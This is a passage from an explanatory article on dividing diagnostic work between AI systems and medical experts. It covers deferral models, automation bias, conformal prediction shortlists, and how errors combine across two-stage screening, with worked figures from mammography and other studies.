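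Forwarding fewer cases also leaves experts more time for each one. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) includes this effect in a model that gives each case a triage score, equal to the expert's expected error minus the AI's. The AI takes the cases with the highest scores, and the experts divide their time among the rest. If the AI takes half of the cases, two doctors can look at each remaining case for the same total effort.

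Raghu and colleagues tested this on photographs of the retina. Each image had independent grades from several doctors and a final grade that doctors had agreed on after discussion. The AI's error rate was 4% and the doctors' was about 5.5%, but the doctors were less likely than the AI to be wrong on about 5% of the images. The best division of cases between them had an error rate of about 3.5%, lower than that of full automation.

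Raghu and colleagues found that even a crude triage score based only on the AI's uncertainty beat both the doctors alone and the AI alone. Predicting the AI's and the doctors' error rates separately did better still. The gain was much larger when they divided the images by the true error rates, which no real system could know in advance. They concluded that improving the choice of cases might now help more than small improvements in the diagnostic model.

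They also found groups of images on which the AI made no mistakes. Sorting by the AI's uncertainty gave an error-free group containing 35% of the images, and sorting by the predicted difference in errors raised this to 44%. A service that considers AI mistakes much worse than human ones could still let the AI close the cases in such a group. But an error-free sample doesn't prove that the risk is zero. By a common rule of thumb, n cases without an error show only that the true error rate is probably below 3/n, so it would take about 10,000 error-free cases to support a threshold of 3 in 10,000.

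### Deferral with products that hospitals cannot retrain

A hospital can't train a purchased product to defer. CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind and Google Research, instead adds a small second model to handle deferral, using only the product's score. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) describes the method. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, but not the image.

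CoDoC uses these records to estimate how often the AI and the clinician are right at each score, and smooths the estimates so that a few unusual cases don't determine them. The difference between the two rates is the "advantage function", in which the user chooses how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity. CoDoC accepts the AI's answer at scores where the AI has the advantage, usually the very low and very high ones, and forwards the other cases to the clinician.

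Dvijotham and colleagues tested it on past mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had breast cancer. These are four of the arrangements they compared:

| Arrangement | Readings per woman | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading, no AI | 2.1 | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 0 | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, forwarding to double reading | 0.7 | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, forwarding to one reader | 0.15 | 64.4% | 96.5% |

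CoDoC with double reading of the forwarded cases matched the programme's sensitivity, raised fewer false alarms and cut readings by two thirds. The one-reader version is 3.2 points less sensitive than double reading, which means about 13 more missed cancers. Dvijotham and colleagues describe this version, too, as more accurate than double reading. Their statistical tests allowed a loss of up to five points before a result counted as inferior.

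At the values assumed earlier, the one-reader version saves about 50,000 readings, worth €250,000, compared with ordinary double reading, but misses cancers valued at €260,000. It roughly breaks even, not counting the benefit of around 100 fewer false alarms. Sending the forwarded cases to two readers instead costs €71,000 more and finds about 16 more cancers, valued at €320,000, so the second reader is easily worth paying for on these cases.

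Dividing the cases doesn't always help. In a second test, Dvijotham and colleagues used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Bangladesh to decide who needed a laboratory test for tuberculosis. CoDoC improved on three of five commercial AI products, but with the two strongest it did no better than the AI alone. To see whether a better deferral rule could have helped, the researchers let the rule forward cases from up to ten separate score ranges and trained it on the test cases themselves. Although this gave the rule an unfair advantage, it gained almost nothing. With those two products and those radiologists, full automation was the more sensible choice, at least for any service that routes cases by the AI's score.

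None of these readers worked with CoDoC. In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) describe the research as purely theoretical and based on historical data. The recorded opinions came from people who read every case, and experts' accuracy may change when they see only the difficult ones.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later system that uses the same idea to grade scarring of the liver. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at early scarring. Dividing the cases between them cut the number that radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%. In theoretical work, *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) considers a changing pool of experts, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) considers the advice that each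 expert receives.

### Whether to show the expert the AI's score

An expert's accuracy on a case may depend on what the AI tells them, but all of these methods assume it is fixed. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) sets out a way to choose both which cases the AI closes and what information the expert sees. The August 2026 revision also estimates the effect of newer AI models.

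They describe human behaviour with a single function, V(x), which is the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after learning the AI's calibrated probability, x, that the answer is "yes". The AI alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If V(x) is lower than that, the AI should close the case, and if it is higher, a person should decide.

A perfectly rational expert who sees the AI's answer would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy that answer. If accuracy is the only goal, letting the AI close cases therefore makes sense only if experts make poor use of its score. Expert readings also cost money, which is a reason to let the AI close some cases even if experts are perfectly rational.

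The shape of V also determines how much to reveal. Suppose the AI scores one case 0.5 and another 0.9. The designer could show people the exact scores or show 0.7 for both. If V is convex, meaning it curves upwards, people do at least as well on average with the exact scores. If V curves downwards somewhere, for example because people stop trying when the AI reports high confidence, vaguer information could give better results.

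All of this assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the designer arrived at it. If that holds, one experiment in which people see every score is enough to predict the results of any other policy.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the assumption on fact-checking. Participants recruited online judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance to win more. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, and it had no internet access. In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's score. They were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI was right 73.3% of the time.

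The averages hid large differences between cases. When the score was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than the AI alone. At a score of 0.5, where the AI was no better than chance, people were right 62% of the time and the AI 50%. V was also approximately convex, so the best policy was to have the AI close the cases where it was confident and show people the exact score on the rest.

In September 2024 the researchers tried five policies on a new group of participants. Each person judged eight statements under each policy.

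| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Exact score | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | No individual score | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People | Exact score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | One of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People | No individual score | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Having the AI close the confident cases raised accuracy by 2.6 points over having people decide every case with the exact score. Having people decide the uncertain cases raised it by 1.6 points over full automation. But once the AI had closed the confident cases, showing people its score on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Those scores were all near the middle, where they give a person very little information. When people decided every case, showing the score added 3.5 points, and three rough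 levels worked as well as exact numbers.

The model's predictions were good, but people did better without scores than it predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easy for them. If the same is true in medicine, the cases left after the AI closes the easy ones will be harder than average for experts too.

People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a confident score of 1 than when it gave a score of 0.5, but this had only a modest effect on accuracy. Overconfidence in their own judgment was a larger problem. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's neglect of the AI's score would add only 0.1.

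Better AI reduces the benefit of dividing the work. The researchers took V from the first stage and replaced GPT-4o's scores with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web search. Sol classified 86.4% of the statements correctly by itself. The best policy would still send 13.9% of them to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but this would improve accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Each additional correct answer would require about 35 human checks, which few services would pay for. If people saw the AI's score and decided every case themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

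These are predictions, since nobody repeated the experiment with the newer model. Some of that model's apparent errors were mistakes in the answer key. The researchers checked 20 statements on which the model disagreed with the key and found that 12 had a wrong or ambiguous label, so the model's true advantage over the participants may be larger.

### Radiologists and AI in a working hospital system

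Specialists treating real patients may behave differently. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 117,063 CT scans read by 389 radiologists for a US academic health system. Doctors had ordered the scans because they suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The health system introduced the AI site by site between August 2019 and July 2022, and 62,915 of the scans were taken after the AI was introduced.

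The AI gives only a yes or no for each scan. It moves the scans it flags to the top of the queue and shows the radiologist where it found the clot, but it doesn't close any cases. In practice, it hardly changed the order in which radiologists read scans. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan, so the product was meant for triage but worked as a second opinion.

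Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. But they rejected a positive result in 1.7% of all scans and overruled a negative one in 1.6%, so the two kinds of disagreement were about equally common. This suggests that the agreement rates differ mainly because the AI flags only about one scan in ten, rather than because radiologists accept negative results more readily, as Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues infer.

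Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned from experience that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. It is unclear which, because the study had no independent diagnosis to show whether the AI or the radiologists were right when they disagreed. The share of scans with a diagnosed clot barely changed, from 10.1% before the AI to 10.3% after, and patient mortality was roughly unchanged. These results are reassuring, but gains and losses could have cancelled out.

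Radiologists also differed widely. Five years after the AI's introduction, some rejected about half of its positive results, while the typical radiologist rejected almost none. A single V(x) for the whole department would describe few of its members well. In the fact-checking experiment, tailoring the policy to different kinds of people gained little, but nobody has shown that the same is true for radiologists.

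This AI could not safely close its negative cases. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in about 1.8% of them, or 180 in 10,000. Under the costs assumed for mammography, closing cases makes sense only if a reader would find disease in fewer than 2.5 in 10,000. Even if half of the clot diagnoses were wrong and reading a CT scan cost ten times as much as reading a mammogram, the rate would still be well above the limit. The hospital also can't pick out the safest negative cases from a yes-or-no result, as it could with a risk score.

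### Automation bias and automation neglect

The two explanations for the radiologists' growing agreement are hard to separate because experiments have found evidence of both too much and too little trust. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates automation bias with an invented example. During a busy session, the AI marks nothing on a mammogram, the radiologist signs it off without looking closely, and both miss a small tumour.

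In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues measured the effect with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. One group saw the AI's results together with the image. The other recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the results and could then revise it.

Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start agreed with them more often, whether the results were right or wrong. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so following it should have helped a good deal, but they also copied its mistakes and gained little. The effect was minimal for life-threatening findings. Radiologists who first gave a provisional diagnosis rarely changed it, even when the AI disagreed, which protected them from bad advice but also meant they ignored much of the good advice. Giving a provisional diagnosis took no extra time. The researchers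 deliberately chose difficult images, which probably made the effects larger than they would be in routine work.

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found automation neglect in a chest X-ray experiment with 227 radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues compare those radiologists with the fact-checkers they studied by estimating how much weight each group gave to its own judgment and to the AI. If the person and the AI make independent errors, the correct weight for each is 1. A lower weight means too little trust in that source, and a higher one means too much. The last two columns convert the weights into probabilities, assuming the person starts from even odds.

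| | Weight on own judgment | Weight on AI | Own 80% counts as | AI's 90% counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay fact-checkers | 1.6 | 0.8 | 90% | 85% |
| Radiologists | 0.87 | 0.26 | 77% | 64% |

The fact-checkers took the AI's assessments almost at face value but trusted their own too much. The radiologists judged their own ability fairly well but heavily discounted the AI's assessments. Some discount is reasonable because a radiologist and an AI reading the same image will share some errors, but a weight of 0.26 is very low. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, while amateurs misjudge their own abilities and trust outside advice.

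Either pattern can make people do worse than a confident AI, so the general argument for closing such cases may carry over to specialists, but the cut-offs of 0.33 and 0.69 do not. They maximise accuracy when every mistake counts equally, and about two thirds of the statements were true. In screening, where fewer than 1 in 100 women have cancer, nearly every examination would fall below 0.33, and a service that closed them all would miss most cancers. A specialist may also have earlier scans and clinical notes that the AI never receives, while the fact-checkers had only a web search. The fact-checkers learned the right answer after every statement, whereas a radiologist may not hear about a missed cancer for months, or ever.

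The finding that scores add almost nothing on forwarded cases is also specific to the experiment, where the forwarded statements had scores near 0.5, which carry little information. If a screening service closes every examination with a risk below 3 in 10,000, the forwarded examinations range from that risk up to about 7%. That is more than a two hundredfold difference, so the scores are still very useful to a reader deciding where to spend time.

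There is better evidence that showing AI output can help doctors who decide every case. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from September 2026, physicians' top three diagnoses included the correct one in 65% of simulated consultations without AI suggestions and 75% with them. This fits the fact-checking result, where the score also helped when people had to decide every case. The consultation study did not test whether suggestions would still help after an AI had closed the cases it was sure about.

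A screening service can show the information late instead of hiding it. In the MASAI trial, according to Conti and colleagues, radiologists read each mammogram first without the AI's marks and then with them. A similar order made the veterinary radiologists less likely to copy the AI's errors, but also less likely to accept its corrections. A service can find out which effect is stronger by recording the reader's opinion before and after the marks appear and comparing both with the eventual diagnosis. It could also use these records, together with the AI's score, to estimate V for its own specialists.

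## Having the AI shorten the list of answers

The AI can also send every case to the expert with a shortlist of answers, instead of closing cases itself. This can help when there are many possible answers, as when a skin lesion could be any of 20 conditions. The simplest shortlist has a fixed length, such as the software's three most probable diagnoses, but three is more than an easy case needs and may be too few for a hard one. Conformal prediction, a statistical method from the late 1990s, varies the length from case to case and lets the designer choose how often the list will include the right answer.

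### Building a list with conformal prediction

The method needs past cases with known diagnoses that the developer did not use to train the software. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, describe the standard version:

1. Run the software on each past case and note the probability it gave to the true diagnosis. The score is 1 minus that probability, so a bad miss scores close to 1.
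2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here m is the number of past cases and α is the share of lists that may leave out the right answer.
3. For a new case, work out the score that each possible diagnosis would have, and list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the one from step 2.

With 999 past cases and an α of 5%, the position is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950. If the 950th score is 0.92, the software lists every diagnosis to which it gives a probability of at least 8%. In a textbook case, where one diagnosis has a probability of 95%, the list has one entry. If the four leading diagnoses have probabilities of 30%, 25%, 15% and 10%, and all the others are below 8%, the list has four entries.

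The list is guaranteed to include the true diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − α. If the new patient comes from the same mix as the past ones, the score of the true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. This is true however good the software is, but poor software needs long lists to reach 95%.

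### Where the guarantee fails

The 95% is an average over all patients. If 90% of patients have common conditions and 10% have rare ones, lists that include the right diagnosis for 99% of the common cases and only 59% of the rare ones still average 95%, although doctors most need help with rare diseases. A hospital can calibrate separately for each disease, but at an α of 5% the formula needs at least 19 confirmed cases of a disease to give a usable cut-off, and many more to give a reliable one.

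The guarantee also fails when the mix of cases changes. If a specialist clinic adopts the same lists and 30% of its patients have rare conditions, only 87% of the lists will include the right diagnosis. A new scanner or a different way of preparing samples can also lower this percentage. The clinic will notice the drop only if it compares the lists with the final diagnoses.

The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of past cases a hospital might have used, so a hospital that calibrates once and then treats thousands of patients may get lists that include the right answer less often than promised. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured this effect on images of nine types of colon tissue, with a target of 90%. When they calibrated with only 10 images, 19% of the calibrations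 produced lists that included the right answer less than 85% of the time. With 200 images the problem disappeared. In the example with 999 past cases, the share of lists that include the right answer will usually be between about 93.6% and 96.4%.

### How long the list should be

Suppose an AI narrows 20 possible diagnoses to a list that averages four and includes the right one 95% of the time. If the expert must choose from the list, final accuracy cannot exceed 95%. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extremes. An expert who always recognises the right answer when it is listed reaches 95%, while a person who guesses at random from lists of exactly four reaches about 24% (95% divided by four).

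For everyone in between, final accuracy is the share of lists that include the right answer multiplied by the expert's accuracy on those lists. A longer list raises that share but usually lowers the expert's accuracy, because there are more wrong answers to choose from. The table uses invented figures for an average expert and a strong one.

| Options on list | Lists with right answer | Average expert on those lists | Average expert overall | Strong expert on those lists | Strong expert overall |
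|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 80.0% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 90% | 96% | 86.4% | 99% | 89.1% |
| 4 | 95% | 92% | 87.4% | 98% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98% | 87% | 85.3% | 97% | 95.1% |
| 20 | 100% | 82% | 82.0% | 94% | 94.0% |

The top row is full automation, and the bottom row is the expert working alone. The average expert does best with a list of four options, while the strong expert does best with eight and does slightly worse with four than with no list. Straitouri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where the best list was longer for better experts.

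They also propose a way to estimate the best length from records of experts working without lists. Suppose that when the true diagnosis is A, experts choose A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. They assume that experts shown a list of only A and C would keep the same relative preferences, and so would choose A in 0.7 / 0.8, or 87.5%, of those cases. In a test based on photographs of ten kinds of object, people alone were right 94.7% of the time and three classifiers 92.8% to 96.4%. The estimated accuracy with conformal lists was about 99%, compared with 97% to 98% for the best lists of fixed length. But nobody used the lists, so the 99% depends on the assumption about preferences. A real person might be more easily misled by the one plausible wrong answer that remains.

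### Forcing people to stay on the list

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, then ran a study in which 2,751 members of the public made 194,407 choices about 1,200 distorted photographs. Each photograph showed one of 16 things, such as a bear, an oven or a truck. People alone were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. The researchers prepared all the lists that the conformal method could produce for each photograph at different values of α. In the strict version, people had to choose from the list. In the lenient version, they could also pick "Other" and name something not on the list.

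People were more accurate with the strict version at every value of α worth considering. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain this by noting that, in the lenient version, people found the right answer outside the list less often than they gave a wrong answer when the list contained the right one. This comparison is weaker than it looks because some of those wrong answers were also on the list, and a strict rule would not have prevented them. The measured difference in accuracy is better evidence for the strict version.

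The experiment also produced a quick way to tune the length of the list during use. A person who finds the right answer on a list of six would presumably also find it on a shorter list that still includes it, so one response gives information about many possible settings. With 120 settings to compare, the method needs about seven responses, instead of 120, to provide some information about all of them.

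It is less clear whether strict lists would help doctors. The participants saw only the photograph given to the classifier, while a doctor with extra information about the patient has better reasons to choose a diagnosis that isn't on the list.

A strict list can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, which *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* calls counterfactual harm. If removing wrong options never makes an expert worse, the harm is the share of cases where the list leaves out the right answer but the expert would have found it alone. For example, a 95% list leaves out the right answer in five of every hundred cases, and if the expert would have solved three of those alone, the harm is 3%. A hospital can calculate this from past records before any patient is at risk. To guarantee at most 1% harm, it needs at least 99 past cases, even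 if the list would have caused no harm in any of them.

On the same kind of distorted photographs, every setting that shortened the lists caused some harm, and the most accurate settings exceeded a 1% limit on harm. A hospital might accept this on average but still find it hard to explain to a patient whose doctor knew the diagnosis and could not enter it. Straitouri and colleagues agree that experts should be able to switch such a system off in extreme circumstances. With that exception, a strict list becomes advisory, though it takes more effort to overrule than an ordinary advisory list.

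*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended strict lists to a series of linked decisions. In an online game, 1,600 people fought a forest fire by choosing which burning square to put out next, while an AI blocked the squares it rated poorly. With the best setting, players did about 30% better than people without help and 2.3% better than the AI alone. Full automation would therefore have achieved most of the improvement, and the last 2.3% required a person at every step. That gain may justify a person's time when a mistake could kill someone, but not for most routine decisions.

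### Letting people overrule the list

An advisory list sets no fixed cap on accuracy because people can choose answers outside it, but its value depends on whether they know when to do so. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial with 450 people and three tasks: naming objects in photographs, identifying emotions in online comments and classifying proper names. For each task, one group had no help, one always saw the software's top three answers, and one saw a conformal list. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to include the right answer about equally often, and told participants how often that was.

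The photograph task had 20 possible answers, as in the example above. The conformal lists averaged 1.68 options and included the right answer 94.1% of the time, so four options is a cautious assumption for good software. In all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal lists than with three fixed options. They were not consistently faster than people without help, probably because they had to read the list as well as the case. A shortlist may therefore save less time than one would expect from the labour substitution ratio.

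Longer lists seemed to help less. When the researchers lengthened the lists of emotions from an average of 2.49 options to 2.77, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, although a difference that small could be chance. A larger concern is that the software alone was right 67.2% of the time on this task, about eight percentage points more than people using the shorter lists. The software alone also did better on proper names, and people with lists beat it only on the photographs.

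Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, gave 600 people a harder problem, with 1,000 possible labels. On difficult but undistorted photographs, participants with conformal lists were right 74.2% of the time when the list was relatively short and 52.8% when it was long. This is partly because the software lists more options for harder photographs. But people also overlooked right answers, since the right label was on the list 60% of the time when they answered wrongly.

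The researchers also added blur, snow or frost to some photographs to imitate a change in the mix of cases. On one group of difficult distorted images, people were right 23.6% of the time without help, only 16.9% with the software's single best guess, and 45.1% with conformal lists. The lists had grown to about 30 labels as the software became less certain, so they still often included the right answer. On another group, the lists averaged 91 labels, and people did no better with them than without help. Longer lists can reduce the effect of such a change, but they aren't guaranteed to grow enough.

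*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no agreed best way for an expert to use an advisory list. A service can learn how its own experts use one by running a pilot and counting two kinds of case: those where the expert chooses an answer outside a list that included the right one, and those where the list lacked the right answer and the expert found it elsewhere. If the second kind is more common, a strict rule that experts must choose from the list would do more harm than good. If the first is more common, the rule might help, though some of those experts would also have chosen wrongly from the list.

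The error count should give more weight to dangerous mistakes. In a standard 95% list, leaving out a melanoma counts the same as leaving out eczema. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) develops theory for building lists around the expected loss from the final decision, which is closer to what a clinic needs. Until such methods are in routine use, clinics can keep a few dangerous diagnoses on every list, whatever their score, as a simple precaution.

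### Diagnosis lists written by language models

Conformal prediction normally needs a fixed set of answers with a score for each. Language models can provide this on multiple-choice questions. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) uses a model's scores for the answer options in medical questions. It calibrates on 30% of each dataset and, for the rest, builds lists meant to contain the correct answer 90% of the time. But a doctor who asks a chatbot for possible diagnoses gets free text, in which the model can name or omit any disease. A list of five suggestions produced this way comes with no guarantee about how often it includes the correct diagnosis.

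A hospital could still calibrate the length of such lists by having the model rank a long list of diagnoses for each past case and recording the position of the final diagnosis. If the final diagnosis is in the top six in 950 of 999 cases, a list of six has the same 95% guarantee as before. Someone has to judge whether two descriptions mean the same disease. If the model omits the right disease from its long list in more than 5% of cases, no list length will give that guarantee.

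The best evidence on how doctors use these lists comes from a 2026 trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. In the trial, 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. A customised version of GPT-4 ranked five possible diagnoses for each case and suggested seven next steps. One group of 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 first answered using their usual resources, such as PubMed and Google, then gave the AI the case and their answers, which they could then revise. In both groups, the AI could also compare its analysis with the doctor's and comment on each diagnosis.

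Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second and 75% with their usual resources. The AI alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section. These percentages are scores on a 19-point scale that covers reasoning and next steps, not the share of correct diagnoses. The difference between 85% and 82% could be chance, although doctors who saw the AI first did 8.9% better on the part covering the final diagnosis and next steps.

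The 75% came from doctors who gave a first answer before seeing the AI. Some of their rise to 82% may have come from looking at the case again, and no group took a second look without AI. Still, an earlier trial that used the same cases and an ordinary version of the chatbot found no significant improvement, so the design of the system probably matters.

The trial found no sign that adding a doctor improved on the AI alone, though it was too small to rule out a modest difference. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and doctors would have less to add to a current model. But each written case already contained the history, examination and test results, so even the "AI alone" result depended on someone who had seen the patient and chosen the questions and tests.

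A list can anchor doctors, pulling their judgment towards the first answers they see, much as automation bias does when software marks a scan. Everett and colleagues suspect that this happened when the AI went first, but did not measure it directly. When the AI went second, the doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so some doctors replaced a better answer with a worse one.

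The doctor's answers also anchored the AI. When it received them along with the case, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases checked, compared with 3% when it worked first. The researchers had told the model to disregard the doctor's answers, but this did not fully work. A second opinion that repeats the first is of little use for catching errors, and the doctor may take the agreement as confirmation. Having the AI produce its list from the case alone, even when the doctor answers first, avoids this problem.

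## Calculating how first-stage errors reach the final result

An expert can't correct a mistake on a case that the AI has closed, or choose a diagnosis that the AI left off a strict shortlist. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in any sequence of tests. If the first test misses a disease and doctors stop there, a second test can't catch it, however accurate it would have been. A false alarm at the first stage does less harm. The expert has to read an extra case, but will usually see that the person is healthy.

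### Two stages in series

Suppose 10,000 people attend screening and 60 of them have cancer. The AI closes 6,000 examinations as normal, including 2 with cancer, and forwards the other 4,000. Prevalence among the forwarded examinations is 58 in 4,000, or 1.45%, up from 0.60% in the whole group. The expert finds 85% of cancers and wrongly recalls 4% of healthy people.

A person with cancer gets the right result only if the AI forwards the examination and the expert then finds the cancer. A healthy person gets the right result if the AI closes the examination or if the expert clears it. When the AI and the expert make errors independently, this gives

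overall sensitivity = AI sensitivity × expert sensitivity

overall specificity = AI specificity + (1 − AI specificity) × expert specificity

The AI forwards 58 of the 60 cancers, a sensitivity of 96.7%, and closes 5,998 of the 9,940 healthy examinations, a specificity of 60.3%. The expert detects 85% of the forwarded cancers, so overall sensitivity is 0.967 × 0.85, or about 82%, which is 49.3 of the 60 cancers. The expert recalls 158 healthy people, so overall specificity is 98.4%. An expert who read all 10,000 examinations would find 51 cancers and recall 398 healthy people.

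Testing in series always lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tropical diseases, therefore recommends starting with a highly sensitive test and following it with a highly specific one. In this example, the AI closes 2 cancers, so even a perfect expert could not raise overall sensitivity above 96.7%. But the expert misses far more, 8.7 of the forwarded cancers. Raising the expert's sensitivity from 85% to 90% would find 2.9 more cancers, while an AI that closed no cancers would add only 1.7.

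Tests in parallel have the opposite effect. The AI and the expert both examine everyone, and the service recalls anyone whom either of them flags:

overall sensitivity = 1 − (1 − AI sensitivity) × (1 − expert sensitivity)

overall specificity = AI specificity × expert specificity

At the threshold used for closing cases, this would recall about 4,200 healthy people, so an AI that can trigger a recall needs a higher threshold. We assume that the higher threshold gives a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, close to the Norwegian results for the highest AI score. We also use this assumption to calculate the result for full automation.

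| Arrangement | Expert readings | Cancers found | Healthy people recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reads everything | 10,000 | 51 | 398 |
| AI closes 6,000, expert reads the rest | 4,000 | 49.3 | 158 |
| Both examine everyone, either can recall | 10,000 | 58.2 | 1,352 |
| AI alone, higher threshold | 0 | 48 | 994 |
| AI alone, threshold used for closing | 0 | 58 | 3,942 |

With the higher threshold, full automation finds 1.3 fewer cancers than partial automation and recalls six times as many healthy people, but it eliminates the remaining 4,000 expert readings. The AI would need a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 98.4% to match partial automation on both measures.

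The difference in cancers found depends on the assumption that experts find 85% of them. In the Norwegian data, radiologists found 78% of the cancers, and the software gave its highest score to 80%. With those figures, full automation would find at least as many cancers as the radiologists, and false alarms would be the main argument against it.

### Errors that the AI and the expert share

Multiplying the two sensitivities assumes that experts would also have found 85% of the cancers in the examinations the AI closed. If so, closing those 6,000 examinations, which include two cancers, misses an average of 1.7 cancers that experts would have found. But the AI may have given the two cancers low scores because they are barely visible. If experts find such cancers only half the time, the average loss is 1. Assuming that experts reading every examination would still find 51 of the 60 cancers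 on average, overall sensitivity is then 50 in 60, or 83.3%, instead of 82.2%.

A correction term accounts for this. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of a bowel infection in French sheep, gives the general formula for two tests in series:

overall sensitivity = S₁ × S₂ + covariance

The covariance is positive when both tests tend to find the same diseased cases. For tests in parallel, the formula subtracts the covariance. Shared errors therefore make closing cases less harmful than the simple product suggests, but make a second opinion less useful.

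Fanshawe and colleagues show how much correlated errors can matter, using a stool test for bowel cancer that 1,309 patients took twice. The first test found 9 of 10 cancers. If the two tests' errors were independent, doctors who acted on either positive result would find 99% of cancers. But the repeat test found no additional cancer, so sensitivity stayed at 90%. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, but the problem is general. A second AI product trained on similar images to the first may find few or none of the cases the first missed.

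*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that researchers often assume tests' errors are independent because this simplifies the math and because manufacturers seldom report how the errors are correlated. Errors can also be negatively correlated. For example, antibodies may appear only after a coronavirus infection has cleared, so an antibody test tends to be positive when a test for the virus is negative.

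Bernstein and colleagues provide the counts needed to check the assumption for mammography. They scored 114,229 past mammograms from one US centre with Mirai, an open-source AI model, and compared the scores with the decisions radiologists had made without it. At one threshold, Mirai would have closed 75% of the examinations, which contained 223 of the 864 cancers. Radiologists had found 63% of those 223 cancers and 90% of the others.

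| | Expected if errors were independent | Actual records |
|---|---|---|
| Closed cancers that radiologists had found | 185 | 141 |
| Forwarded cancers that radiologists had found | 531 | 575 |
| Forwarded healthy people whom radiologists had recalled | 2,296 | 3,373 |

Assuming that the AI and the radiologists make errors independently overestimates the number of lost cancers by 44 and underestimates the number of remaining false alarms by more than a thousand. The AI and the radiologists tended to find the same healthy breasts suspicious, so closing three quarters of the examinations removes only 63% of the false alarms.

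For a service considering a change, the figure that matters is the net loss of cancers relative to its old workflow, which at the higher threshold is 141, not 223. The service would also avoid 85,220 readings and 5,803 unnecessary recalls. A lower threshold would close 41,127 examinations and lose 30 cancers, or 7 per 10,000. Raising it to the higher threshold would close another 44,093 examinations and lose 111 more cancers. That is 25 per 10,000 additional examinations closed, compared with an average of 17 per 10,000 for all examinations closed at the higher threshold.

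This measure depends on the workflow being replaced. Bernstein's radiologists read each examination once, whereas a European programme would have to count every cancer that either of two readers would have found. The measure also leaves out the 82 cancers that both Mirai and the radiologists missed. That is reasonable when deciding whether the change does harm, but a service choosing between AI products should count them, because another product might have found some.

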